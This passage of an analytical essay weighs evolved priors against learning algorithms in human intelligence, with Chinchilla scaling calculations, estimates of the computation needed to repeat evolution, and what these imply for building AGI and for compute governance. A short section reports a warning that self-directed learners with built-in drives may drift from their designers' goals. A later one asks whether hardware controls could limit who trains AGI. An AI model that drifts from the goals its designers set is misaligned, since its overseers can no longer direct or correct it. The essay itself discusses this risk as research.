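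Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, tries to separate priors from the learning procedure by considering how old a skill is. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that evolution may well explain why people learn to see and move so easily. All our ancestors needed to move well, so people may have an "unbelievable prior" for it. He thinks he could already recognise cars well enough to drive at five, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house.

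Mathematics and programming are too recent for natural selection to have prepared people for them. If people learn these subjects quickly and reliably, Sutskever says, they "might have just better machine learning, period". He accepts that models do better than the average person in both subjects, but not that they are better at learning them. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career.

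This argument counts against an evolved prior about mathematics, but not against older priors that also help with it. Reading, for example, relies on older visual circuits. A programmer could draw on older abilities to track objects, follow instructions and plan a route to a goal. Very abstract priors could help as well. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, patterns that contained no mathematics or code sped up the learning of both. Sutskever specifically rejects a "complicated" prior, but a simple, general one would be hard to tell apart from a better learning procedure.

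People also designed programming and mathematics for one another. Programming languages use words such as "if" and "while", and mathematicians have dropped notations that their students found confusing. People may learn these subjects quickly partly because the subjects suit the human mind. But the learning is not always quick, since most adults have had about a decade of mathematics lessons.

Sutskever suggests that evolution provided part of people's value function, their sense of how well things are going before they know the result. He describes a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to decide which socks to wear. This evolved sense could help people with new subjects. The teenage driver can tell that she is driving badly without anyone scoring her. Human ancestors never had to prove theorems, but a mathematician's feeling that a proof is not working could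 depend on the same evolved sense.

The reply that people reuse older knowledge also has a weakness. Pretrained models are trained on more mathematics and code than any person could read, so if prior knowledge were all that mattered, they should learn a new skill in these subjects at least as efficiently as people do.

### How much data a larger model could save

Larger models learn more from each token, so a model as large as the brain would need less data. Patel calculates how far this could go with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

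L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other two terms are the loss added by having a limited number of parameters and a limited amount of data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs.

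The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a given amount of computation, the loss is lowest when a 1% increase in parameters would reduce it by as much as a 1% increase in data:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The parameter term is then β/α times as large as the data term, so the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now give the model unlimited parameters. The parameter term disappears, and the data term can grow to fill its place without raising the loss. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that achieves this,

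B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The answer depends on the exponents. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil et al., 2024) reconstructed much of Hoffmann's data and got different estimates, because the original team's fitting software had stopped too early. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) found that the formula's errors are largest when model size and data are far out of balance, and reduced them by raising the sum of the two terms to a power *k*. This *k* drops out of the calculation above, since two models with the same loss must have the same sum.

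| Source of the exponents | α | β | Most data that unlimited parameters could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1-fold |
| Videau and colleagues, published training runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7-fold |
| Videau and colleagues, their own training runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7-fold |

Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, compared with about 5 trillion parameters in the largest models. With Hoffmann's or Besiroglu's scaling exponents, a 20-fold increase in parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of a little over four.

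Patel's calculation assumes that the original model had the best balance of parameters and data. Developers often train a smaller model on extra data because it is cheaper to run afterwards. If a model had ten times the ideal amount of data for its size, unlimited parameters could cut the data needed by a factor of about 29 with either set of exponents. That is still far below 200,000, and Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

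However, the formula may not apply to anything like a brain. Two hundred million words for 100 trillion synapses is one word per 500,000 synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five training runs from their main estimate because the formula fitted them badly, and these runs had the least data for their size, under 0.4 tokens per parameter. The brain's ratio is about 200,000 times lower. Some of the five runs also had much higher losses than others that used similar computation, so making an ordinary model enormous could save less data than the formula predicts.

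### Training methods that save data

Gwern objects that scaling curves describe one way of training and are weak evidence about others. He thinks they give, at best, a loose lower limit on how efficiently a network could use data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar point about the Chinchilla law, which assumes that fresh text is always available. With a fixed collection of text, ordinary training soon stops improving the model. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that larger models and more passes through the text help only up to a point, after which both increase the loss.

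Other methods can move that point. The main experiments in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a person. The researchers set weight decay, which steadily shrinks every connection towards zero, to 30 times its usual strength. Larger models then kept improving instead of memorising the text. Combining the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. The paper estimates that standard methods would need about five times as much text to match these results, even with unlimited computation.

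*q0* (2026) goes further by training a varied population of models for hundreds of passes and combining their predictions. It reports a 12.9-fold reduction in the data needed, as measured by loss, and a 16-fold reduction as measured by accuracy on other tasks. Small changes to the training procedure also matter. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), a model with 153 million parameters performed best after 112 passes through a billion tokens. When the researchers used smaller batches and cut the documents into new sequences for each pass, it kept improving until pass 240.

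These savings support Gwern's objection, since a 16-fold saving exceeds the 8.5-fold saving that unlimited parameters could give under the Chinchilla law. The two can't simply be multiplied, because their baselines differ. But a 16-fold saving would only reduce the ratio from 200,000 to more than 12,000. And by Byrnes's way of counting, a model that reads everything 240 times hasn't learned from a small amount of data.

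Gwern thinks the amount of training data could be cut much further. He proposes training a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and perhaps more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million carefully chosen words. His proposal builds on grokking, in which a small network memorises the answers to arithmetic problems and then, after much more training, starts solving new ones. He suggests that today's models stop at memorising, and that repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) could move a very large network from memorising towards a more general solution. Such a network would forget most of its training text, much as people do.

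If Gwern is right, people learn efficiently mainly because they have large brains and a suitable way of training them, and have little need for detailed evolved priors. But nobody has tested the proposal at that scale, and one commenter replied that a well-tuned network can learn general solutions smoothly without being enormous. One pass through the text would take about 8 × 10²² arithmetic operations, only about a quarter of the computation used to train GPT-3, but the network would need many passes and a huge amount of memory. Gwern suggests starting with small networks and unusually hard arithmetic problems, to see whether the method makes the networks improve faster as they get larger.

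### Learning one more skill

Patel also makes an argument that doesn't depend on counting a lifetime's data. He says a pretrained model still needs far more data than a person to learn each additional skill, even though it should no longer be short of priors. In his view, such a model needs 100 professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated person does not. When someone repeated this claim on LessWrong, another commenter asked whether any research supported it.

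In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel draws his evidence from the industry that supplies training data. Companies hire hundreds of experts to create examples for a single skill, such as polishing Word documents. In the later stages of training, a model may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do a textbook exercise once or twice. This evidence shows how much data companies use, which may be more than they need. They want a single model to work reliably for millions of customers and, as Patel points out, they can spread the cost of training over billions of uses.

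A few studies come closer to measuring the gap. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared people and models that chose their own goals and tried to discover which combination of ingredients achieved each one. During learning, people chose the right combination 40% of the time, compared with 4–8% by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse. In a test afterwards, people averaged 64% and most models scored lower. Most models also scored lower than people on unfamiliar goals, where people scored only 15%. People seem to have learned more from their practice, but these results don't suggest a hundredfold difference.

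Other evidence is mixed. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews recent research and concludes that language models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all the levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the median human tester.

Astra's result, like the models' scores in the ingredients task, comes from learning within a single session, which leaves a model's parameters unchanged. A model that picks up a new notation this way loses it when the session's text is gone, while a person can remember it for years. Patel's claim may therefore be right about lasting skills even if it is wrong about temporary ones. But the data needed for a lasting skill also depends on the training method. *Pre-training under infinite compute* describes methods for giving a model additional training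 on mathematical text that were 17.5 times as data-efficient as simply continuing its pretraining.

None of these studies compares how much practice a pretrained model and an educated adult need to acquire the same lasting skill. Researchers could invent a programming language, give both the same textbook and exercises, and test them weeks later without the book. If the model needed 100 times as many exercises despite knowing far more about programming, a lack of relevant knowledge would be unlikely to explain the gap, and Sutskever's suggestion that people have a better learning procedure would become much more plausible.

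## What the evidence means for the search for general intelligence algorithms

What researchers should look for when trying to build a general intelligence depends on where human intelligence comes from. If it comes from one compact learning procedure, they need to discover that procedure. If it comes from a large set of specialised tools, no single discovery will be enough. If it comes from a good learner combined with a lot of prior knowledge, they need both the learner and a source for that knowledge.

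### Collecting tools

The economist Robin Hanson compares the brain to the chemistry of single-celled organisms. Such an organism makes many more enzymes, the molecules that drive its chemical reactions, than it needs in any one environment. The surplus uses resources, but evolution can recombine the spare enzymes when conditions change. Similarly, random changes improve a computer circuit more easily if it has several times as many logic gates as it needs. Hanson suggests that human brains are general because they too have an extra-large set of tools, in this case mental ones, along with some simple ways of searching for useful combinations.

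This would explain why people can often recover abilities after brain damage, and why they use less of the brain for a task as they get better at it. It could also explain how human abilities grew so quickly without much change to the brain. Hanson thinks our ancestors may finally have had enough tools to copy one another reliably, and culture could then search for new combinations much faster than evolution.

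Conjecture reaches a similar view from the study of cognitive biases, which psychologists usually treat as errors. On its account, each bias relies on some regularity in the world, and evolution can find such regularities much more easily than a way to reason from first principles. Even science works piecemeal. Darwin, for example, built his theory from the similarities between species and a vague idea that the world was very old, long before anyone understood the underlying molecules.

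If this is right, there is no master algorithm for a small team to discover. Hanson expects fairly steady progress as developers collect better tools, with occasional jumps when an unusually useful tool appears or a set of tools becomes good enough for an important job. That would give everyone else more warning than a sudden discovery would.

The genome has room for many tools, but the recent history of AI only partly fits this prediction. Developers have used one type of network, the transformer, for text, pictures and games, without writing a separate tool for each. A trained transformer may still have learned thousands of specialised tools. Hanson and Conjecture could therefore be right that a finished mind contains many such tools but wrong that a designer has to build them.

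### Writing the learning algorithm by hand

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes predicts that people will write the learning algorithm themselves. He compares the human genome to the code that a programmer writes to train an AI system. A child's learning corresponds to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. Evolution has no counterpart on the computer, because programmers design the learning algorithm instead.

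Byrnes's main argument is that automated search is poorly suited to finding learning algorithms. A search has to run each candidate, often millions of times in all, so it works best for algorithms that take little computation to run. People also need a search most when an algorithm is too complicated to write by hand. A program that labels photographs fits both conditions, since it runs in a fraction of a second and has to capture a great deal of detail about the shapes and colours of things like trucks. A learning algorithm fits neither, because one run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and the algorithm itself rests on a few simple principles. His examples include the principles that something seen once will probably turn up again and that things are often made of other things.

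Those principles are inductive biases, so even such a compact algorithm comes with prior assumptions. But they are very general and would take up little space in a genome or a program. Byrnes's approach works only if these biases are enough for a learner to acquire everything else in one lifetime.

He also points to how engineers have usually borrowed from nature. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't evolve flying machines over many generations by selecting the ones that stayed up longest.

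Byrnes's later essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) uses the human cortex as proof that an algorithm for general intelligence exists. Byrnes thinks the cortex learns from scratch and has about 100 million repeating units. The same brain design has produced farming, science and rockets without modification. A person learning to pilot a new kind of remote-controlled robot gets much better within a few hours, without anyone first doing research to adapt the human brain to the robot.

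This route depends more on researchers' time than on hardware. Byrnes guesses that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people in essentially every field) might take only 0 to 30 person-years of further work. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superintelligence develops from language models.

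The main objection is that a short algorithm can still be very hard to find. There are 2^1000 programs that are 1,000 bits long, and knowing that one works doesn't tell us which. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet developing them took many years. Another notes that neuroscience is an old field, and neuroscientists still haven't found the brain's core algorithm, if it has one. Someone replied that large training runs have only recently become cheap, so earlier researchers could not have tested their ideas properly.

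Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years, but he gives some exceptions, such as putting wheels on suitcases. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the work that remains after the first impressive results, not the decades of work that may come before them.

A programmer could also mistake part of the brain's design for all of it. If some of the cortex's early tuning develops without experience, as the mouse experiments on edge detection suggest, copying only the learning rule would produce a worse learner than a baby. The programmer could add the missing assumptions by hand, but would first need to know what they were.

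### Searching for the algorithm automatically

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, doubts that people can combine all the building blocks of general intelligence by hand. He lists dozens of possible blocks, from memory systems to rewards for curiosity, and thinks many more may be undiscovered. Each has several variants, and a variant that works well with one set of blocks may fail with another. The successful attempts he cites combined only about 6 to 13 blocks.

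Clune's alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, an outer loop that learns how to produce general intelligence. It would have to search for network architectures and learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which the learners develop. Clune considers generating environments the hardest of these tasks, and researchers had barely started on it when he wrote.

Clune bases his optimism partly on the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to write whole vision systems by hand. Later they designed detectors for features such as edges and let a program learn how to combine them. From around 2012 they let networks learn everything from the data, which worked better and carried over to new tasks more easily. Clune expects learning algorithms themselves to go from being designed by hand to being learned. He also argues that this is the only approach certain to be possible,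 because Darwinian evolution has already produced the human mind.

In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported some of the best evidence so far for this approach. They used a machine to discover a rule for reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Many agents played video games while a separate network determined how each agent should update itself from its experience. The researchers trained this network to improve the agents' scores. The resulting rule outperformed human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games, and it also did well on games that weren't used in the search.

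In 2021 Byrnes wrote that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, and that he knew of no machine-designed one with state-of-the-art results. The second point no longer holds. But Oh and colleagues chose the agents' basic architecture and the games, whereas evolution had to leave everything to the search. They also used gradient descent to adjust the rule while the agents were still learning, which takes much less computation than waiting to see which agents survive. The search found better settings for part of an inference engine that people had mostly designed.

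Clune says that an AI-generating algorithm would probably produce a complex machine whose workings nobody understands, and for that reason he would want people to keep trying to build intelligence by hand. Byrnes expects such a machine to run many orders of magnitude less efficiently than one that programmers had designed, because they can't rewrite the slow parts if nobody can tell which parts do what.

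### What it would cost to repeat evolution

The most expensive version of an outer loop would repeat everything that evolution did. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated this cost in a report on when AI might transform the world. As Epoch AI explains in a summary, she treated computing power as the key bottleneck and used several facts about biology to estimate how much developers would need. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her calculation for evolution:

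10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second per animal = 10⁴¹ operations

The three figures are the time since neurons appeared, which is about a billion years, the average number of animals alive at any moment, and the amount of computing done by the nervous system of a typical animal, which is about as complex as a small worm.

Repeating evolution would take about 10⁴¹ operations, roughly 200 trillion times the largest published estimate for training an AI model, which is about 5 × 10²⁶. If a computer chip did two trillion operations per joule, this would use as much electricity as the world now generates in over 400 million years.

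Raising one mind takes far less computation than evolving it. The researcher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. Eighteen years at that rate comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a nine-hundredth of the largest published training run. Researchers who already had the human learning procedure and its evolved priors would need only that much computation, because they would not have to repeat the evolutionary search.

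Evolution also used a huge amount of computation to obtain its information. If the useful part of the genome holds 64 megabytes, 10⁴¹ operations comes to about 2 × 10³² per bit. Much of that information concerns the rest of the body, so the number of operations per bit about the brain was higher still. But these figures are little guide to how much effort it would take to get the same knowledge in some other way. For example, a programmer needs only a few seconds to type in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related.

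Cotra intended the figure as a rough upper limit, since she assumed that methods designed by people would be at least as efficient as natural selection. She gave it a weight of only 10% in her forecast. Other ways of calculating the computation required give very different answers.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations |
|---|---|
| Nervous systems of all animals (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| The same, with neuron models that range from very simple to very detailed (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
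| All sunlight reaching Earth, turned into computation at the theoretical limit of efficiency (Ege Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ |
| The same sunlight, at the efficiency of the human brain (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| The same sunlight, at the efficiency of the whole human body (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| A simulation of the whole Earth, molecule by molecule (a blogger) | 10⁶⁰ |

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, calculated how fast a computer would have to be to simulate 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution in a single year. Their answer was between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, and the table gives the total for the year. (Their own inputs seem to imply a low end of about 10³⁴ per second, or 3 × 10⁴¹ in total, which is close to Cotra's figure.)

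The estimates from sunlight don't depend on counting animals or neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt regard them as upper limits, since most of what sunlight does on Earth processes information less efficiently than a brain does. It is mildly reassuring that the estimates are close to Cotra's number, but they include sunlight that falls on bare rock, which has no bearing on how hard it is to design a mind.

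All these figures could be much too high because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Greater intelligence can even be a disadvantage if it needs more energy or delays maturity. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, skip mutations that are always fatal and give the candidates progressively harder tests.

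Shulman and Bostrom can't say how much computation this would save, but suggest it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 10 orders of magnitude would reduce the total from 10⁴¹ operations to 10³¹, which is 20,000 times the largest published training run. A saving of 25 would reduce it to 10¹⁶, which a gaming graphics card doing 10¹⁴ operations per second could finish in under two minutes. Nobody should expect a saving that large, but the calculation shows that the total for evolution is a poor guide to how much computation a well-designed search would need.

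The figures could also be too low. Cotra counted the computation done by animals' brains, but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several attempts to correct this. One adds at most about 10³⁰ operations, which is negligible next to a total of 10⁴¹. Another, the molecular simulation in the table, raises the total by 19 orders of magnitude. The right figure depends on how detailed a world must be for intelligence to evolve in it. The grids and games that researchers already use suggest that useful learning needs very little physical detail, but none of them has produced anything like a human mind from scratch.

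### Whether evolution would succeed again

Cotra's total also depends on one attempt being enough. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets like ours, a searcher might have to repeat evolution about a million times. That would raise the total to 10⁴⁷, the top of the range that Ahuja and Schmidt report for this objection.

Earth's history can't easily rule out the possibility that human-level intelligence very rarely evolves. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe in which it evolves on most planets with life and one in which it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of them. In both, everyone who asks how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and they disagree about how to correct for it.

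Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to explain the disagreement. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows all this discovers that she is in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

One answer uses the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from the observers who exist. All the people in the heads world are in the first ten rooms, compared with 1% in the tails world. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads is 1 / (1 + 0.01) = 100/101.

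The other answer also relies on the self-indication assumption, under which a person's own existence is evidence for possibilities in which more observers exist. Before the woman knows her room number, she should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning the number exactly cancels this factor of 100, so the probability of heads is one half.

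Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, since a universe where it is easy would contain far more observers like us. The assumption could outweigh opposing evidence a trillion trillion times stronger. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to settling a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that we evolved isn't evidence either way, so researchers need other evidence.

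The best evidence comes from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately from us. The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, but not in octopuses, so these cases are evidence that complex learning isn't extremely hard to evolve.

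Animals such as octopuses don't show how likely evolution was to take the last step to human-level intelligence. No other living species has reached that level, and humans may have prevented any from doing so by occupying the niche first. Octopuses may also learn in a way that would never scale up to human intelligence. The wormlike ancestor they share with humans already had neurons, which seem to have evolved only once and may have arisen by luck.

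This evidence matters most to someone who wants to build general intelligence from scratch. A programmer who studies the human brain, or trains a model on human writing, starts with the results of the only process known to have produced it.

### Pretraining in place of evolution

Developers of language models obtained a great deal of prior knowledge by training large networks on human text, without repeating evolution. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's report, concludes that her assumptions about the benefits of greater scale mostly held up, but that her central forecast of AGI in the 2050s now looks too late. The models that changed people's minds used far less computation than she estimated for evolution.

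Supporters of this approach often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. He argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that make better use of growing computing power eventually outperform these programs. For example, chess programs that searched through huge numbers of moves beat programs based on expert understanding. He advised researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space, objects, agents and symmetries, and instead to build methods that can discover such things.

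That list is close to Spelke's core knowledge. The results on games and puzzles support Sutton's view when data and computing power are plentiful, since GPT-6 Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games without anyone building a theory of objects into it. But they count against his view when data are scarce. EMPA learned games about as fast as people did because its designers had built in ideas about objects and agents.

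Sutton doesn't think language models follow his advice. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that they imitate what people say and get no feedback from the world on whether they were right. He also said they have no real goal, because predicting the next word doesn't change anything outside the model. Because they start from human knowledge, he expects systems that learn from their own experience, as all animals do, to eventually outperform them. He thinks understanding how a squirrel learns would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

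Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, replied a few weeks later that animals are a misleading model because they don't start from nothing. He cites a newborn zebra that can soon run, much as Zador cites colts. Developers can't repeat evolution, so they use pretraining on internet text, which he calls "crappy evolution". He thinks this produces a different kind of mind from an animal's, and he compares language models to ghosts that imitate people.

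Sutton and Karpathy therefore disagree mainly about evolved priors. If a squirrel learns most of what it knows, Sutton's programme can begin with a nearly empty learner. If Karpathy is right, such a learner would lack the evolved priors that make a squirrel's early experience useful, and its designers would need a substitute for them. The evidence from newborn animals supports Karpathy, but a newborn zebra's ability to run is weak evidence about how much of human reasoning is innate.

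Pretraining gives a model both a store of facts and some general ability to reason, and Karpathy suspects that the facts interfere with the reasoning. He would like to remove most of the memorised knowledge and keep a small "cognitive core" that looks up facts when needed. He has guessed that this core might need only about a billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in the largest models. His plan applies the two-part model of intelligence to engineering, and it would give researchers another way to find a compact inference engine, by extracting it from a large model that already works.

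Nobody knows whether general reasoning can be cleanly separated from prior knowledge. Players in Dubey and colleagues' altered games became much worse at solving problems once they could no longer use what they knew about objects, so some of what looks like general reasoning may be the use of such knowledge. But the gains from training on cellular automata suggest that a network can learn at least some useful ways to reason without any facts about the world.

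### A learner modelled on infants

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose deliberately building both the learner and its priors. They object that a language model learns essentially nothing once people start to use it. Human engineers choose its data, decide when to switch between kinds of training and check the results, all of which a child does for herself.

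Their design has three parts:

- System A learns by observing. It predicts what will happen next and builds up a model of the world, as infants do when they get used to the sounds of their native language.
- System B learns by acting, as toddlers do when they learn to walk.
- System M decides which of the two should be learning, from what, and when. It might direct attention towards a face, start a period of exploration, or replay memories while the learner sleeps.

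Systems A and B help each other. A good world model from System A lets System B simulate actions, and System B can move the learner's eyes and hands to collect more useful data for System A. Imitation requires both systems because the learner has to work out how another body's movements correspond to its own.

Most of the evolved priors would go in System M, which Dupoux and colleagues propose should stay fixed throughout the learner's life, like an inherited table of rules. Many of these rules could be simple. For example, Dupoux and colleagues describe infants' preference for faces as a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. The design resembles Byrnes's account of the brain, which has learning areas and inherited steering circuits, but System M does more than the steering circuits because it also selects the method of learning.

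Each part depends on the others from the start. System A needs data that System B collects, System B needs a model that System A has learned, and System M needs signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues would solve this problem with an outer loop. A set of numbers, serving as a genome, would specify System M and the starting state of the other two. The learner would live a simulated life, and its results would determine how to change the genome. The simulated worlds would become more varied and less predictable as evolution proceeded.

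The outer loop, which searches for good priors, gets only one data point from a whole life, so it is expected to need millions of lives. The total computation therefore depends on how much one learner needs to grow up. A gaming graphics card that does 10¹⁴ operations per second does about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If that were enough for one life, a million lives would take 3 × 10²⁷ operations, about six times the largest published training run. If each life instead took 6 × 10²³ operations, based on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation and an 18-year childhood, a million would take more than 1,000 times that run. Simulating the worlds the learners live in would add to both totals. An efficient inference engine would therefore greatly reduce the computation needed to search for good priors.

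Dupoux and colleagues offer their design as a blueprint but have not built it. They think fully autonomous learners of this kind are probably decades away. It's unclear how much of the design is necessary. Astra's results with a better memory suggest that some benefits of lifelong learning don't require a new architecture. A system that must keep improving for years would be a harder test of this.

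A system that chooses what to learn is also harder to keep to its designers' goals. Evolution favored animals that reproduced, but animals pursue substitutes such as play and tasty food, which sometimes leads to addiction or self-harm. Dupoux and colleagues warn that artificial learners with built-in drives could go wrong in similar ways. They suggest that people should be able to inspect System M and intervene in it. They also ask whether a machine with signals that work like pain or fear would deserve moral consideration.

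### One graphics card or a thousand

Governments can monitor large data centres much more easily than they can monitor individual researchers, so the amount of computation needed for training affects who could control AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A card that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about nine and a half months to do a thousandth of that.

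If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could train such a system once somebody published the method. He therefore thinks it would help governments only slightly to know where the giant data centres are and what they are running. Researchers would be doing the dangerous work by experimenting with small models and sharing their code, which he considers almost impossible to regulate. He thinks campaigns against language models could even help researchers trying to replace them with something more powerful, because those researchers can present their work as the safer option.

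The LessWrong essay that compared driving lessons to fine-tuning disputes the forecast. Its author accepts that the core of intelligence may be simple and that the code to train an AGI might fit into a few hundred lines. But the world is complicated, and learning about language, physics, other people and tools takes computation however short the code is. Methods that need less data, such as practising inside a learned model of the world, mostly use more computation for each example. He therefore thinks training will need at least 1,000 times as much computing power as the best consumer graphics card provides, and that controls on computing hardware will stay useful.

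Both sides can agree that the learning algorithm is short, but they disagree about how much computation it takes to fill a learner with knowledge. Byrnes's forecast requires that the cortex starts without useful content and acquires it with little computation within one lifetime, so that a machine has no computationally demanding evolved priors to recreate. The essayist's reply requires that a good part of human efficiency comes from priors and long experience, and that machines can obtain substitutes only through a lot of computation. If evolved priors turned out to be important but easy to write down, training could take little computation even though Byrnes was wrong about the brain.

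Byrnes has also said that his forecast relies more on estimates of how much computing the brain does than on people's ability to learn from little data. The essay's explanation of the data gap therefore doesn't affect much of his case. But his estimate has to be well below Carlsmith's, because at 10¹⁵ operations per second, a single gaming card would take about 180 years to do the computing a brain does in an 18-year childhood.

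| What the operations would pay for | Operations | Share of the largest published training run |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming card for a year | 3 × 10²¹ | 1/160,000 |
| A human brain for 18 years, on Carlsmith's estimate | 6 × 10²³ | 1/900 |
| A thousand gaming cards for a year | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1/160 |

Even the essayist's minimum of a thousand cards would be a problem for existing rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A thousand cards running for a year would stay below that threshold, and many companies and universities could afford them. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then have to watch many more organisations. The case for hardware controls is much stronger if the true requirement is a million cards, which the essayist's "at least a thousand" does not rule out.

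Training and running a model also require different amounts of computing power. The essayist is much less confident that an AGI would need a data centre after training, since a finished model can be far smaller than the system that produced it. He thinks it might fit on a consumer graphics card, though it probably couldn't improve itself much on that hardware. Controls on large training runs would then have to be combined with protection for the finished model, because anyone who obtained a copy could use what it had learned without repeating the training.
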